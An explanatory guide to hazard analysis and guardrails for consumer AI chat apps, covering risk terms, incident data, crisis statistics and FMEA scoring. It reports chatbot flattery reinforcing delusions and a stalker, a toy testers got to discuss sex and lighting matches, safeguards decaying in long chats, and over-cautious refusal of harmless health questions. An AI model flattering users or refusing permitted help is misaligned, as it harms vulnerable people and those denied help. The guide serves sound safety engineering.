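# Designing guardrails and hazard analysis for consumer AI products

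## What hazard analysis and guardrails mean for a consumer AI product

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a product could hurt people. Engineers have done it for decades for missiles, aircraft, cars and medical devices, mostly on paper and before anyone gets hurt. Makers of consumer AI products (chat apps, companions, assistants, talking toys) now need to do it too. Guardrails are the measures they put in place to prevent or limit the harm.

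Hazard analysis and guardrails protect both users and the company. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lists among its goals preventing serious harm to users or others, protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm", and making the models useful to people. These goals can conflict. For example, an app that ended every conversation when the word "suicide" appeared might seem legally prudent, but it would leave a user in crisis without a response.

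Suppose a company runs a general chat app with voice and memory, and ten million people send it 200 million messages each week. A fault that occurs in one message in a million would occur about 200 times a week, so the company cannot dismiss rare failures as one-offs.

### The basic terms, in one example

On Monday a user of this app writes that she has lost her job and sees no point in going on. The app replies with concern and gives her the number of a crisis line. On Thursday she starts a new conversation and asks how much of a common painkiller is too much. The app gives her only the accurate answer it would give the parent of a feverish child.

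*Harm* is injury or loss that affects a person's body, mind, finances, reputation or privacy. In this example, the harm would be poisoning. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write product standards, defines harm more narrowly, covering only health, property and the environment. A chat app needs the wider definition because it can also lead to lost savings or an exposed secret.

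A *hazard* is a state or behaviour of the product that can lead to harm. In the example, the hazard is that the app gives overdose information to someone in crisis. The same words sent to the parent are not a hazard, so a maker cannot find this hazard by reading replies without knowing who received them.

A *failure mode* is a way in which a part or step of the product can go wrong. For example, the memory may have carried the lost job over to Thursday but not the despair, or the software that screens messages may score each one separately. Several failure modes can usually lead to the same hazard, and fixing one leaves the others in place.

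*Foreseeable misuse* is use that the maker did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. If the company built its app for emails and homework, a user who treats it as a counsellor is misusing it in this technical sense, which implies no blame. ISO/IEC include the behaviour of children, older people and people with disabilities in what a supplier should predict. The industry can now foresee the counsellor case, since OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that people were turning to ChatGPT for life advice, coaching and support.

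*Risk* combines how severe a harm would be with how likely it is. ISO/IEC split the likelihood into three parts: how many people face the hazard, how often a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. In a made-up example, 10,000 of the app's weekly users are in acute distress, and 2 percent of them, or 200 people, ask a question like Thursday's and get a plain answer. If something prevents the harm nine times out of ten (a friend calls, the user has second thoughts), nothing intervenes for the other 20 people each week. The maker has little influence over how many of its users are in distress, but it can change the answer and put the crisis line back on the screen.

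A *guardrail* is any feature of the model, the software, the interface or the company's procedures that prevents or limits harm. For example, the software could give the model a short note on Thursday about Monday's warning sign. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes such a guardrail, called a "safety summary". It is a brief factual note about earlier warning signs, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns.

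ISO/IEC advise against labelling products "safe", because the public takes the word to mean freedom from all risk. For example, they recommend "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". They ask for tolerable risk, the level that people accept in a given context under "the current values of society". When a type of product is only a few years old, its maker has to argue much of the case that its risks are tolerable.

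### The parts of the product

A typical AI chat app has at least eight parts, and a hazard can start in any of them or in the way they interact.

| Part | What it does | One way it could fail | Who controls it if the maker rents the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Produces the replies | Agrees with a user's delusion | The supplier; the maker chooses which model to rent |
| System prompt | Gives the model the maker's standing instructions | Asks for warmth and omits any mention of minors | The maker, within the supplier's fixed rules |
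| Input and output classifiers | Sort messages and replies into categories such as "possible crisis" or "no concern" | Score a grave message as mild | Often shared: the supplier offers filters, the maker configures them or adds its own |
| Memory | Carries information from one conversation to the next | Keeps the lost job, drops the despair | Usually the maker |
| Tools | Let the model search the web, send messages or buy things | Send a private message to the wrong person | Usually the maker |
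| Interface | Presents the text, voice, warnings and buttons | Hides the crisis number behind a menu | The maker |
| Account and age settings | Determine which protections apply to whom | Treat a twelve-year-old with a false birth date as an adult | The maker |
| Human reviewers | Read flagged conversations and act on them | Fall behind over a weekend | The maker, for its own team |

Microsoft's *Mitigate potential harms*, a training page for developers, groups many of these guardrails into four layers: the model, a safety system of filters around it, the system message together with "grounding" (trusted material that the software adds to the prompt), and the user experience. The scheme has no obvious place for human reviewers or account settings, which matter a good deal in a consumer product.

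OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name another adult as a contact in the account settings. The feature becomes active only if that person accepts within a week. When automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, the app tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small trained team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short notice without any transcript. A failure at any of these steps can stop the feature from working, and it does nothing for users who never set it up.

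Many makers rent a model from a supplier instead of training one, so they don't control most of its training, though some can fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). Microsoft's *Infuse responsible AI tools and practices in your LLMOps* calls the model and the safety system "typically platform layers", common to many applications. The other two layers depend on the application's purpose, according to the workshop guide *Risk Mitigation Layers*, so the maker is responsible for them. The maker's instructions to the model also have limits. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* separates hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. For example, a maker can have the model insult users who ask for a roasting, but not help someone build a bomb.

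A teddy bear called Kumma shows how little this division of labour guarantees. The Singapore company FoloToy sold the $99 bear with an OpenAI model inside. In 2025 testers at PIRG, an American consumer group, got it to talk at length about sex and to explain how to find and light matches. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). The news agency AFP then found the bear on sale at the same price, running on ByteDance's chatbot platform. A supplier can cut a maker off, but the maker can then put another model into the same toy, and the tests done with the old model no longer apply.

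Model suppliers also ask developers few questions before giving them access. PIRG tried the developer sign-up at five suppliers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", Futurism reported, and only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models. Kumma had improved a year after the first tests and now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). PIRG tested the finished toy, so its result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a different model and how much from FoloToy's own work.

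### Why a chat app is unlike a toaster

ISO/IEC wrote their guide for products of every kind, and most of it carries over. Four differences make the work harder.

A toaster's designer can list nearly everything people will do with it, including sticking a fork in it, but people bring whatever is on their minds to a chat app. OpenAI gave the example of a user who says, after two nights without sleep, that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. The company conceded that ChatGPT might take this as play and reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. A list of banned topics would not help much here, since neither sleep nor driving would be on it, so the maker has to reason about kinds of people and situations.

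A language model also behaves less consistently than a product like a toaster. It usually generates text partly by chance, so the same question can bring nine good answers and then a bad one. A single passed test therefore proves little, and makers have to estimate the failure rate over many tries. Common Sense Media's *Risk Assessment* (2026), a review of AI toys, found that 27 percent of the outputs were unsuitable for children, although every toy had guardrails.

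Unlike a toaster, a chat app keeps changing after its release. Whenever the maker rewrites the system prompt or the supplier replaces the model, the maker's earlier test results no longer describe what people are using. Some updates improve the app. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update to ChatGPT's default model cut the responses that fell short of the company's standard in such conversations by 65 to 80 percent. Other updates make the app worse, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 did by making ChatGPT more prone to flatter its users.

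Some of the gravest harms from chat apps build up over weeks, unlike a burn from a toaster. A user may come to depend on an AI companion, or a delusion may grow with each agreeable reply, even if no single message breaks a rule. Plaintiffs have alleged harms of this sort in lawsuits over chatbots. Guardrails can also weaken during long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that ChatGPT might point to a hotline at the first mention of suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have stopped. Daily Voice reported that PIRG's testers found something similar in two of the seven toys they tried in 2026, whose filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

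Safety summaries are one response to this. On OpenAI's internal tests of difficult cases, the new measures improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm scenarios by 50 percent within long conversations, and by 39 percent across separate conversations on the model that was then ChatGPT's default. The company published these gains without the starting levels, so an outsider cannot tell how often the app still fails. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but the guardrail can still fail by recording something wrong about the user.

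Slow harms are also hard to detect in ordinary business figures, because a user who is growing dependent looks like a loyal customer. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks. It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, but dependent and loyal users can both return daily.

### Where the methods came from

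The US military developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the 1940s to make munitions more reliable, and published a procedure for it in 1949. The analyst goes through a system part by part and asks how each part could fail, what would happen as a result and how bad that would be. NASA used a version for the Apollo programme, and Ford adopted the method in the 1970s after problems with its Pinto car.

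Aviation had long relied on trial and error. Engineers flew an aircraft until something went wrong, corrected it and flew again, a method *The History of System Safety* calls "fly-fix-fly". It worked best with low, slow aircraft and was unacceptable for nuclear weapons. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) traces the alternative, system safety, to the Atlas and Titan missiles of the 1950s, when each engineer was responsible for the reliability of one component and nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within eighteen months of the fleet entering service. Investigators attributed a large share of the early losses to design, operations and management. The later Minuteman missile became the first weapon with a formal system safety programme.

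Leveson argues that reliability and safety are different properties. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing-leg sensors and engine software each worked as specified but interacted in a way that destroyed the spacecraft. The painkiller example can have the same structure. The memory may have stored exactly what its designers chose to store, the classifier may have correctly labeled Thursday's message harmless on its own, and the model's answer was true. If so, making each part more reliable would not change the outcome.

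System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe decisions and missing feedback between the people and parts that control a product. Its use on AI is recent. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies without a structured method try STPA on a small scale, with one or two people working on a single threat, and that all AI companies publish whichever method they use.

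Red-teaming means trying to make a product behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. The practice began in military exercises and spread to computer security before it was applied to AI. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. According to Microsoft (2024), the team imitates attackers' tactics and also looks for failures that can happen without an attacker, such as harmful content.

### The stages of the work

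Leveson puts 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety in the early phases, when engineers settle the concept, the requirements and the architecture. That is the case for starting on paper. ISO/IEC begin with the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and move on to intended use and foreseeable misuse, then to the hazards, then to the size of each risk, which the maker reduces until it is tolerable. With the testing that an AI product needs, the order becomes:

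1. Describe the product, its parts and its users, and list the harms to look for.
2. Analyse the hazards on paper, with FMEA, STPA or both.
3. Red-team the product.
4. Test it with ordinary users, who do things that no adversary would think of.
5. Choose the guardrails and set how strict each one should be.
6. Decide whether to release, and record the reasons and the remaining risks.
7. Watch the product in use and act on what turns up.

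Makers usually repeat this process. Microsoft advises developers who use its Azure OpenAI models to measure the risks, add mitigations in layers and keep measuring, with new metrics for risks that nobody anticipated. A new guardrail also needs its own hazard analysis because, as ISO/IEC warn, a measure against one risk can create another. For example, a filter that blocked every question about painkiller doses would stop the user on Thursday, but also the parent of the feverish child.

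## Describing the product, its users and the harms to look for

All later analysis depends on a written description of the product. If the description leaves out children, the hazard analysis will probably omit hazards to them, and testers will have no reason to look for any. The description needs only a page or two, which should cover what the product is for, what else people will do with it, who will really use it, who else it can affect and what it can do in the world.

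### A description of the chat app

The company with ten million weekly users might write this:

The app is a general assistant that people type or talk to. The company built it for writing, schoolwork, everyday questions and conversation. It runs on a model the company rents from a supplier. The app remembers facts from earlier conversations and searches the web. It can text someone in the user's contacts if the user taps to confirm. It cannot spend money or make images. Ten million people use it each week and send 200 million messages. The terms set a minimum age of 13, and users who give an age under 18 get stricter settings. People will also use the app as a counsellor, a doctor and a romantic partner. Some users will be under 13, in crisis or delusional, and a few will want help to hurt someone. The app can also affect people who have never opened it, such as the people its users write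 to or talk about.

The product's capabilities determine which harms go on the list. Education Week (2026) reported a survey by the child-safety group Thorn in which 4 percent of teenagers said that someone had created a deepfake nude of them. The chat app cannot cause this harm today because it makes no images. If the company adds an image generator, deepfake nudes go on the list, and the victims may be people who don't use the app. The texting tool already adds a harm, because a user can have the app write an angry message to a former partner at three in the morning and send it with one tap.

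The sentence about counsellors and partners covers foreseeable misuse. The evidence that it happens is strong, though estimates of how many people do it are poor. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found reports that put the share of AI users who seek such support from AI anywhere from 3 to 70 percent. The paper's own estimate is 27 percent, and it attributes the spread to mismatched data sources and the lack of standard definitions. For the chat app, 27 percent would mean 2.7 million people, though not all of them in any one week. Even 3 percent would mean 300,000 people, far too many to dismiss as unusual.

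Emotional reliance is just as predictable. In 2020 OpenAI supplied its language model to Replika, an app for creating AI friends. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that many users fell in love with their companions, and some wrote on forums that they needed them to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicide, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the reporters that some harm to users was foreseeable and had been foreseen.

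The minimum age in the terms of service is poor evidence of who uses the app. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds in August 2026, teenagers were already using the ordinary one for schoolwork, questions about daily life and companionship. In Pew Research Center data charted by Scientific American, 59 percent of surveyed teenagers used ChatGPT. Younger children use these apps too. Chatbots on Character.AI reportedly exposed an 11-year-old to sexual and violent content, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms.

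A description also goes out of date. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time and that its users are becoming more diverse. The maker should date the description and decide what will trigger a review, such as a new feature, a launch in another country or a new pattern in user reports.

### Harm from the design and harm from misuse

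Runyon, in *Human layer of AI*, describes how Cecely Richard-Carvajal of Article One, a human-rights consultancy, helps companies map risks before they build. Richard-Carvajal separates harms that come from a product's design from harms caused by bad actors who misuse it. Social media feeds, which companies design to hold people's attention, cause the first kind of harm by amplifying sensational and emotionally harmful content even when everyone uses them as intended. Bluetooth trackers were meant for finding lost items, but they led to the second kind when stalkers began slipping them into victims' handbags.

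Chat apps can do both kinds of harm. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users was a design harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked, and that users liked flattery. The AI Incident Database lists an allegation that ChatGPT reinforced a Pittsburgh man's stalking and threats against women. OpenAI can close a stalker's account, but closing accounts doesn't address flattery, because no user has broken a rule.

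The person who uses the app as a counsellor fits neither example neatly. The user means no harm, and any damage comes from how the app replies, so it makes more sense to file this case under design, where the maker will have to fix it. Some harms belong under both headings. A controlling partner who reads someone's stored conversations is a bad actor, but the company chose to store them and to show them without a passcode.

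### Where to find candidate harms

The quickest way to start is with a published taxonomy of harms. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), the MIT AI Risk Repository condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 types, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities and damage to the information ecosystem. For each type, the maker can write down how the app could cause it or why it could not. This helps keep a team that has been thinking only about suicide from forgetting a whole category, such as discrimination. But the types are too broad to lead anyone directly to a specific case, such as the user who mentions despair on Monday and asks about painkillers on Thursday.

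Incident databases supply that kind of detail. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three of them and, after removing duplicates and reports without actual harm, counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC, and 6,129 came from the news monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's own page showed about 18,100 entries in autumn 2026, but that total includes "hazards", by which the OECD means events that could have led to harm.

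*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database gained 148 entries from May to July 2026, bringing its numbering to 1,618. Atherton had counted 108 for the three months to January. Eleven of the 148 involve chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal dangers. A product team could read all eleven in an afternoon and ask whether its own app could have done the same. Another 27 entries concern scams and impersonation. Most of the victims in these cases never chose to use an AI product, which fits earlier research, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, that the people harmed are often not the system's users.

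These counts are a poor guide to how often harm happens. Atherton warns that clusters partly reflect what the editors happened to research. For example, the summer batch has a large group from Kosovo because Atherton worked backwards through local election coverage there. According to Booth (2026), the database consists of media reports that people submit, so it misses harms that no journalist hears about. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 1,901 incidents involving firms that file with the US securities regulator and found that those firms themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of them. A maker can therefore use a database to learn that a harm is possible, but a harm's absence from it doesn't mean the harm is rare.

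Complaint logs give more direct evidence about the maker's own product. In March 2025 Sam Altman and other leaders at OpenAI received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails brought the behaviour to the company's attention. They were an early sign of trouble, but a support team that sorts messages into complaints and praise might have filed them as praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had no other way to see the scale of the problem, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for distress.

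Logs also leave out people who never write in to complain. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. She had no complaint to make, and nobody else knew there was a problem to report.

Workshops can turn up harms that haven't happened yet. Runyon reports that Richard-Carvajal and colleagues have clients play "bad actor personas" to imagine how someone might misuse a product. In a workshop for the chat app, one participant could play a jealous ex-boyfriend who knows the user's passcode and wants to find out who she is seeing. The app's memory would give him months of what she has confided in it, and the texting tool would let him write to her friends in her name. Neither harm would show up in a test of the model's replies.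 The method depends on the participants' imagination, though, and bad actor personas will not reveal harms that happen without a bad actor. The maker can add personas who mean well, such as a widower who talks to the app every evening, or a twelve-year-old with a false birth date.

People affected by a product know things that workshop participants would have to guess. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, collects chat logs from people who have suffered AI-related delusions. Researchers who drew partly on its work analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, Tech Policy Press reports. They found evidence that user and chatbot both feed the delusion, and compared the chatbot to a "flywheel" that keeps it going. That many messages can show in detail how a delusion develops, but 19 people are too few to show how common such delusions are. People who still believe their delusion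 are also unlikely to hand over their logs as evidence of one.

Clinicians have seen many cases and can tell a maker which replies would make a crisis worse. The independent evaluator Transluce worked with more than 30 clinical experts to define 14 chatbot behaviours for its 2026 mental health evaluation. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven are less clear-cut, and Transluce identified them only during the work. One of these is helping with creative writing when the details suggest that it is about the user's own suicide. A checklist written at the start would have omitted this behaviour, so a maker should expect to revise its list of harms once testing begins. It should also consult more than one clinician, because experts can disagree. When OpenAI had experts judge whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed only 71 to 77 percent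 of the time.

### Small percentages of many people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At that rate, the chat app's 10 million weekly users would include 15,000 people showing such signs.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users (OpenAI) | People a week in the chat app | Share of messages (OpenAI) | Messages a week in the chat app |
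|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 7,000 | 0.01% | 20,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 15,000 | 0.05% | 100,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot | 0.15% | 15,000 | 0.03% | 60,000 |

The three groups overlap, so the total is between 15,000 and 37,000 people. The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

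Numbers this large affect practical decisions. If human reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 15,000 people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, the company would need about 31 full-time reviewers. A crisis guardrail that worked for 99 percent of those people would still fail 150 of them.

The estimates are rough. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results a good deal, and that a system sensitive enough to catch most of them will also flag some harmless ones. The figures also date from 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, but neither it nor the company's May 2026 post on sensitive conversations gave new percentages. If the 0.15 percent rate still held, 900 million users would include 1.35 million such people a week. The chat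 app's own share could be higher or lower, and the app's developer should measure it as soon as possible.

Counting visible signs also gives a much smaller number than counting people at risk. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the danger, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 percent of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. In the chat app, that would be 500,000 to 1.5 million people. Most of them will never have a crisis, but a flattering model is more likely to hurt them than other users.

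Averages can hide the same people, so the description should cover heavy users separately. OpenAI's first report on teenagers put their average use of ChatGPT below 15 minutes a day, with fewer than 2 percent using it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Two percent of a million teenagers is 20,000. When OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Heavy use may have made them worse, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. In either case, the maker knows to look for harm among heavy users.

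### Rating how bad a harm would be

The maker next rates the severity of each harm on the list. Likelihood stays out of this rating, because a team that mixes the two tends to mark a death down to "moderate" on the grounds that it probably won't occur. A simple scale for the chat app could have four levels:

| Severity | What happens to the person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | An annoyance that is over within a day | The app gives the wrong opening hours and the user wastes a trip |
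| Moderate | A loss that takes time or money to put right | The app gets a tax deadline wrong and the user pays a fine |
| Serious | Lasting damage from which the person can recover | The user withdraws from friends over several months and needs treatment |
| Grave | Death or permanent injury | A user in crisis takes an overdose after the app answers a question about doses |

The examples matter because people disagree about severity even when they have the facts. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read reports of the same ten incidents and rated each on ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, which statisticians conventionally call "fair". This was a small pilot, but a product team has even less to go on because it is rating events that haven't happened.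 The team can at least do what the reviewers did, which was to rate separately and then discuss their differences. The disagreements are useful because they often show that two people had different victims in mind.

Combining the ratings from a long list of harms into one average for the whole product can hide the grave ones. Suppose that each week the app gives 200,000 people wrong opening hours (slight, 1 point), and that 20 people in crisis get a plain answer about overdoses with nothing else to stop them (grave, 4 points). The average severity is 1.0003, so the product looks almost harmless. If the number of wrong opening hours then doubles, the average falls to 1.00015, which looks like an improvement even though the app has become worse.

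Adding up the points is no better. The opening hours would score 200,000 and the overdoses 80, so the company would spend its whole safety budget on correcting opening hours. The points only rank the levels of severity, so adding them wrongly counts four wasted trips as equal to a death. FMEA's risk priority numbers, which multiply severity by other scores, have a similar weakness.

The company should therefore list the two harms separately and set a limit for each. For wrong opening hours, an error rate that users will tolerate may be enough. For the overdose answers, the company should investigate every case it learns of.

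## Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) shows where in a product harms could start, which a list of harms does not. The team starts from the product's parts and traces each possible failure to the people it could hurt, then scores the failures to decide which to fix first. The search for failures suits a chat app fairly well. The scoring is much weaker, and the car industry dropped the traditional score from its handbook in 2019.

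### The procedure

FMEA needs people who know different parts of the product. For the chat app, that could mean an engineer, a designer, someone from customer support and a clinician. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, sets out the steps as car makers follow them. Applied to the app's crisis classifier, they look like this:

1. List what each part is supposed to do. The classifier is supposed to flag any message which suggests that the user may be in danger.
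2. Find the ways each function could fail. It can fail completely (the classifier crashes and flags nothing), partly (it catches plain statements but not slang), by excess (it flags song lyrics) or by doing something nobody intended (it puts a crisis banner on a tablet that the whole family uses).
3. Trace the effects of each failure as far as a person. A teenager who writes in slang never sees the crisis line.
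4. Trace the causes. The classifier's training examples may have contained very little slang.
5. Write down the existing controls, both those that prevent the failure and those that would reveal it.
6. Rate severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings. The result, between 1 and 1,000, is the risk priority number.
7. Starting with the highest numbers, choose actions and give each one a named owner and a deadline.
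8. When an action is complete, rate the failure again.

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen failure modes of applications built on language models, including calling the wrong tool and drifting off course over several steps of reasoning. A team that runs out of ideas at step 2 can borrow from this list.

### Five rows for the chat app

The team has to decide what the ratings mean before it gives any. Suppose it fits the four severity levels to the ten-point scale, so that slight harms get 1 to 3, moderate ones 4 to 6, serious ones 7 or 8 and grave ones 9 or 10. An occurrence rating of 2 means one to nine cases a week, and each further point means ten times as many, so 4 means hundreds and 8 means millions. A detection rating of 1 means that the company would almost certainly notice the failure before it hurt anyone, and 10 means that it has no way of noticing. With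 invented ratings, part of the table might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect on a person | Likely cause | Existing control | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keeps the lost job, drops the despair | Someone in crisis gets a plain answer about overdoses | It stores facts and leaves out moods | None across conversations | 10 | 4 | 9 | 360 |
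| Crisis classifier | Misses a crisis message late in a long conversation | The user never sees the crisis line | It scores each message separately | Reviewers read flagged conversations only | 10 | 4 | 8 | 320 |
| Texting tool | Picks the wrong contact | A private message reaches the wrong person | Two contacts share a first name | The user taps to confirm | 6 | 4 | 5 | 120 |
| Trained model | Refuses a harmless health question | The user goes without useful advice | Over-cautious training | Users can report bad replies | 4 | 8 | 3 | 96 |
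| Interface | Shows a crisis number that does not work in the user's country | Someone in crisis reaches nobody | The list of numbers is out of date | Staff check the list every month | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |

To deal with the missed crisis messages, the company adds a classifier that reads the whole conversation, and an overnight scan that passes worrying conversations to human reviewers. Suppose tests suggest that misses will fall from about 160 a week to 8. The team lowers occurrence from 4 to 2 and detection from 8 to 5, which makes the new score 10 × 2 × 5 = 100.

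Severity stays at 10 because a missed message is as dangerous as before. Barsalou notes that better prevention or detection doesn't change the severity rating, and that lowering it usually takes a new design concept. For example, if the crisis line were always on the screen, a missed message would be less dangerous.

### What is wrong with the score

The rescored failure may kill someone, yet it now has the same score as any failure rated 4, 5 and 5 (4 × 5 × 5 = 100), such as the app losing a half-written essay. Wheeler (2011) explains in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that the ratings, like the four severity levels, are only rankings, so multiplying them is meaningless.

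Missed messages in the chat app fell twentyfold, but the rating on its occurrence scale only halved, so this improvement lowered the score by no more than half.

The scores are also hard to interpret. Wheeler points out that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different scores, which are unevenly spread. The memory row's score of 360 is higher than the scores of 862 of those combinations, though it looks middling on a scale that runs to 1,000.

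The crisis number that doesn't work ranks last in the table, below the refused health question, because this failure is rare and the company checks for it. A team that worked down the list until its budget ran out might never fix it, although it could be the cheapest repair of the five.

### Action priority and the severity rule

Car makers' standards have moved away from the score in stages. In 2009, SAE International, which writes standards for vehicle engineers, played down the use of a cut-off score. In 2019, the American and German industry groups AIAG and VDA published a joint handbook that replaces the score with "action priority", as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains. The team looks up its three ratings in a table to find a priority of High, Medium or Low. Severity counts most and detection least. For a High, the company must act or document a strong case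 that its current controls are enough. For a Medium, it should do one or the other, and for a Low, action is optional.

To compare the two systems, Barsalou generated 10,000 random sets of ratings. Action priority marked 3,199 of them High, and 249 of those had scores below 100, so a company that acted only on scores of 100 or more would have skipped them. Real ratings are not random, so the proportions would differ in practice. Barsalou's version of the lookup table gives these results for the chat app:

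| Failure | Severity, occurrence, detection | Score | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory drops the despair | 10, 4, 9 | 360 | High |
| Classifier misses a late crisis message | 10, 4, 8 | 320 | High |
| The same, after the new guardrails | 10, 2, 5 | 100 | Medium |
| Text goes to the wrong contact | 6, 4, 5 | 120 | Low |
| Model refuses a harmless health question | 4, 8, 3 | 96 | Medium |
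| Crisis number does not work | 10, 2, 3 | 60 | Low |

Action priority rates the lost essay Low and the rescored classifier higher. But it also rates the crisis number failure Low, so under the handbook, the company could take no action on a possibly fatal failure.

In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026), nine medical physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario rated 63 ways that radiotherapy could go wrong. The analysis combined the lowest occurrence rating, the highest severity rating and the average detection rating for each failure. Action priority then selected 7 failures as High or Medium. The older method selected the same 7 and 23 more, because its guidelines take the top quarter of scores and everything with a severity of 8 or above. Action priority left out the machine colliding with a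 patient, for example, which had a severity of 9.

Rangel and colleagues still prefer action priority, which they found quicker and clearer, but their results raise doubts about its stability. When they used the worst rating anyone gave on each scale, action priority selected 38 failures instead of 7, while the older method selected 30 either way.

A chat app maker can avoid much of this trouble with a simpler rule, which is to act on every failure rated 9 or 10 for severity, whatever its other ratings. It can then use action priority to sort the rest. Acting need not be expensive. For the crisis numbers, a daily automated test call to each line might be enough.

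### Letting a language model write the first draft

Filling in hundreds of rows is tedious, so people may want to give the job to a chatbot. Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2025), in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, tested this on six types of product with known hazards: fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry-erase boards and bath toys. In November 2023 they gave ChatGPT 3.5 the same six prompts for each product. The prompts asked for failure modes, then an FMEA table, then ways to reduce the risks, then advice for designers, users and regulators. Thirteen product safety experts returned 24 assessments, none for the bath toys.

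The experts rated the lists of failure modes higher than the scores in the FMEA tables. About 79 percent of their ratings for the completeness of the lists were "good" or higher, as were 71 percent for accuracy. For the scores, 54 percent of the ratings on severity were "poor" or "fair", as were about 70 percent on occurrence and 65 percent on detection.

Some experts were surprised at how much ChatGPT covered, including the failure of safety devices. But its fire extinguisher analysis left out the pressure vessel, a major part that needs regular inspection. It also mixed up failure modes with their causes and effects, and recommended keeping fire extinguishers wherever people use dry-erase markers. One expert said its advice about the hammer would make as much sense for a steak or an airplane. When Collier and colleagues gave the prompts to GPT-4, Copilot and Perplexity, each found some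 failures that others missed, which is a reason to use more than one model.

The study was small, and the experts had no human-written FMEA to compare with ChatGPT's. The models of 2026 are also far more capable than ChatGPT 3.5 and would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But no model can reliably score occurrence unless the company gives it data on how often the chat app's classifier misses a message.

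Later work has concentrated on giving the model better source material. *From Documents to Database* (2025) presents an interactive application that drafts FMEAs for industrial equipment from reference documents. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, finds that software can extract failures from free-text records such as maintenance logs, but that the work still depends on good data and expert knowledge. The chat app's team could have a model propose rows from complaint logs and incident reports, then check the rows and set the ratings themselves.

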